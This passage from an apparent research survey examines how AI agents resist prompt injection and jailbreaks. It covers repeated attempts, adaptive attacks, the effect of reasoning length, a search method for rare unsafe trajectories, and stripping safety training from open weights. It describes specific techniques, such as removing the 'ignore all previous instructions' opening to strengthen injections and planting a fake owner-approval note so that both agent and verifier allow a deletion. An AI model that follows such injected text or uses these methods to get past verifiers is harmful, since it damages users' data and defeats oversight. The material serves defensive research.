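A low success rate per attempt can still leave an agent exposed, because an attacker can send many emails or plant instructions on many web pages. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

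$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

When each attempt has a small chance $q$ of succeeding, a defence that cuts $q$ to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. The same arithmetic applies to rare unsafe draws in a large search.

Real attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

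The formula overshoots because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks, and 0.54% of them succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about two thirds of the tasks. But all of the successes, about 15, came from a single task, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

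More generally, if $q$ varies between tasks but stays fixed within each one, the share of tasks that an attacker breaks is at most what the formula gives for the average $q$, because $1-(1-q)^k$ is concave in $q$. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise $q$, and then the formula may underestimate that share. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the developer notices the repeated attempts and blocks the attacker.

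The newest figures are much lower. On a set of attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected from public competitions, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Opus 5 failed 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, failed 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was still weakest in computer use, where it failed 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts.

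Best-of-N can also multiply an attacker's chances within a single request, because every extra candidate is another chance to fool the verifier.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some that train the model and some that filter its inputs. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that either approach is robust.

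A model can do worse on a benchmark after people add newer attacks to it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, after the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The new version also had nine more scenarios, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

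In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in four open models. They took seven prompt injections that began by telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions, and deleted that opening. The shorter attacks worked better on every model, probably because safety training had taught the models to distrust the familiar phrase, so an order without it looked more like ordinary content from a tool.

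Search gives the attacker another target, the verifier. If the verifier reads the files in "old_runs", someone could plant a note there saying that the owner has approved the deletion. The same note might lead the agent to propose the deletion and the verifier to allow it. Drawing more candidates won't help, because they would all come from the same poisoned context. Claude Code's verifier avoids this by ignoring tool outputs.

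Filtering the attacker's prompt may not solve the problem either. Nahin and colleagues found that widely used safety classifiers, including Llama Guard, failed to flag the prompts that made their search systems unsafe. A verifier that judges the proposed action has a better chance of working, because deleting someone's files does the same damage even if the prompt looked harmless.

### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

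The best-known studies of test-time compute and attacks are about longer reasoning, not selection among samples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned but didn't train them against the attacks. In the text tests, they also didn't tell the models to think about security.

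In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a chosen answer, such as 42. One attack filled the space with examples in which the model gave the attacker's answer. Another used a second model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. Longer attacks and more attempts worked better, but at any given strength, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

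Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, so resistance didn't increase steadily. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, they worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

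More reasoning didn't help much when the rule was unclear. When asked to obtain harmful information, the attacking model often rewrote the request as an innocent one, such as a general comparison of tools for online privacy. The target model answered, and the grader counted the attack as successful because the answer was still relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies. That explanation seems fair, but real attackers can exploit the same ambiguity.

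Longer reasoning also failed against some attackers with access to the model's internals. When they could insert unlimited artificial tokens, which don't correspond to any text, they succeeded almost every time. An attacker may also be able to write a prompt that makes the model reason only briefly, which leaves it easier to fool. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack.

### When the reasoning itself is the weak point

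Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set the reasoning length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of prompt injections, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed, as in the earlier study.

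These results cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead, the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B kept the injected instruction out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its resistance to revealing secrets fell by roughly 60%.

The explanation resembles the one for repeated attempts, since each extra token of reasoning is another chance for the secret to appear. Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning and what it can cause. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, whereas an injected instruction that appears there does no harm if the model doesn't follow it.

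But if an agent calls tools while it reasons, the harm can happen before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls inside their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of injections Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. A verifier that checks every call could prevent those calls, but hiding the reasoning from the attacker wouldn't.

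Results from products are mixed too. In the tests of Opus 4.8 without outside checks, extended reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Developers can't assume that a higher reasoning setting is safer in every environment.

Wu and colleagues say that the effect of best-of-N and other parallel methods on robustness is largely unexplored. In image generation, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) reports that larger test-time budgets generally lowered attack success on four sets of adversarial prompts but slowed generation. It is unclear whether this carries over to agents.

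### More computation for models that are already robust

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest why extra computation helps in some tests and not others. A model can benefit from a safety instruction only if it can still follow instructions while under attack. They argue that this is more likely when the model was trained on data similar to the attacked data, and call this idea the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH.

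The researchers tested it on three related models that take images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. In one test, the attacker used the model's internals to alter an image step by step until the model gave a false answer, such as calling a football a cube. As a defence, they told the model to trust a text description over the image, and repeated a correct description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

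| Model | Adversarial training | No description | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The defence helped the most robust model far more than the others. When the attacker was limited to smaller changes in the image, the defence also helped the lightly trained model, and the number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes keep the image closer to the model's training data.

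However, most of the gain for the strongest model came from giving the description once. Repeating a correct answer in the prompt is also rather different from reasoning for longer, so McDonald and colleagues ran another test in which the models reasoned step by step about 200 attacked images. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but the differences between the gains are small for a sample of 200 images.

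The strongest support comes from a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Letting it reason for thousands of tokens per image made it significantly more robust, but only after researchers had adversarially trained its image-processing component.

RICH is about longer prompts and longer reasoning, so it may not apply to choosing among samples. InferenceGuard does choose among samples, and it helped a model without safety training more than a safety-trained one, though the safety-trained model had much less room to improve.

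Training can also teach a model to use its reasoning for safety. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests, rewarding it for safe answers to the harmful requests and helpful answers to the rest. Under four kinds of jailbreak, it balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than models they had trained on the same prompts by other methods. It also used more reasoning on ambiguous requests, so here the fine-tuning determined how the model used its test-time compute.

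### Rare failures that a few runs miss

All of these comparisons depend on finding the failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unsafe path on some task, five test runs will miss it 95% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A deployed agent that performs the task 10,000 times will take that path about 100 times.

Lin and colleagues built a system called BOA that searches for such paths deliberately. It uses the agent's real sampling settings, but it explores many possible continuations and gives priority to those that look likely to become unsafe. It extends the text four tokens at a time, runs any complete tool call in a test environment and continues from the result. A judge model scores the trajectories for safety. BOA ignores trajectories that are too unlikely compared with a typical one of the same length, and defines the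 safety score over the rest as

$$S = \frac{\sum_{r\ \text{safe}} \Pr(r)}{\sum_{r} \Pr(r)}.$$

A score of 1 means that every sufficiently likely trajectory is safe.

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 72 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench with four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Even on the tasks that all four models had handled safely when they always picked the most probable token, Llama-3.1-70B had an average score of only 0.88. Over all the tasks, the two best models scored 0.53 and 0.52. The search took two to six minutes per task, which is fast enough for a developer to run it before release.

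The system also tested two defensive prompts against the seven prompt injections. Telling the model specifically not to trust instructions in outside data raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.42 to 0.93. A more general safety reminder raised it almost as much, to 0.91, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.40 to 0.33. Running each case only once could easily have missed this difference.

The scores may not match the rate of unsafe behaviour in use. The formula weights each trajectory by its probability, but Lin and colleagues describe the score in their experiments as the share of explored trajectories that were safe, and BOA explores unsafe-looking ones more often. A search for trajectories that the judge rates as unsafe will also tend to find safe ones that it wrongly flags, which is over-optimisation in a different direction. Lin and colleagues compared BOA only with a single run per task,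 so the results don't show how many failures 20 or 100 ordinary samples would have found.

BOA would be a good tool for the missing comparison between search and fine-tuning. A developer could run it on the agent and its verifier as one system, then on a fine-tuned version of the agent. Low-probability failures matter for both approaches because training can make an unsafe action rare without removing it, and a verifier can miss such an action when it appears.

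### When the attacker has the weights

Search is part of the software around a model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that software, so no verifier checks the output. They can also use search for the opposite purpose, by drawing many candidates and keeping the most harmful one.

Safety training is stored in a model's weights, so it is still there when someone downloads the model. A little further training on harmful examples can remove it, usually while leaving the model's underlying abilities intact. Anthropic tests versions of its own models with less harmlessness training to measure what they could do. One such version of Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 on running a simulated voter-suppression campaign, while the fully trained model refused the task.

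Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) tested several methods on LLaMA3-8B that prepare a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. The methods did poorly when the attacker's harmful data differed from the data the developer had prepared for. An attacker with the weights can choose any data and keep training until the protection fails.

If an attacker can fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service, an outside verifier is more durable than safety training, because the developer still runs the model and can keep the verifier separate from the attacker's training. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, the verifier is the first safeguard they can remove.

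It also matters whether the attacker can change the weights or only read them. Some of the jailbreaks in Kim and colleagues' tests used the model's internals to find a harmful prompt but didn't change its weights. Good results against such attacks don't show that a model would stay safe after more training.

### Unfamiliar tasks without an opponent

A verifier that misses one dangerous action in 1,000 may be good enough for ordinary work, when nobody is looking for the system's weakest point, even if an attacker could find that action and cause it repeatedly. But that error rate was measured on familiar tasks, and it may be much higher on new ones.

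Some evidence suggests that extra reasoning helps with unfamiliar inputs. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on ordinary photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify, and its accuracy generally improved as it reasoned for longer. However, the test measured recognition rather than safe action. They also point out that a model needs to tell instructions from data, have a suitable safety rule, know that rule and apply it to the new case. Their experiments show that reasoning can help with applying the rule. If no rule covers the situation, more computation may not supply one.

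Fine-tuning has an uneven record on new tasks. MOSAIC, for example, had mixed results on unfamiliar benchmarks. A separate verifier can have the same problem if its training data came from familiar tasks, but it can abstain on cases it is likely to misjudge if its confidence estimates are reliable.

Suppose the disk-space agent is deployed at a company that keeps its only copy of some audit records in "old_runs". The agent's training didn't cover this fact, and a verifier that relies on the same general knowledge would probably approve the deletion. Training can make the agent more likely to ask the owner, and a verifier can block the deletion until the agent has asked.
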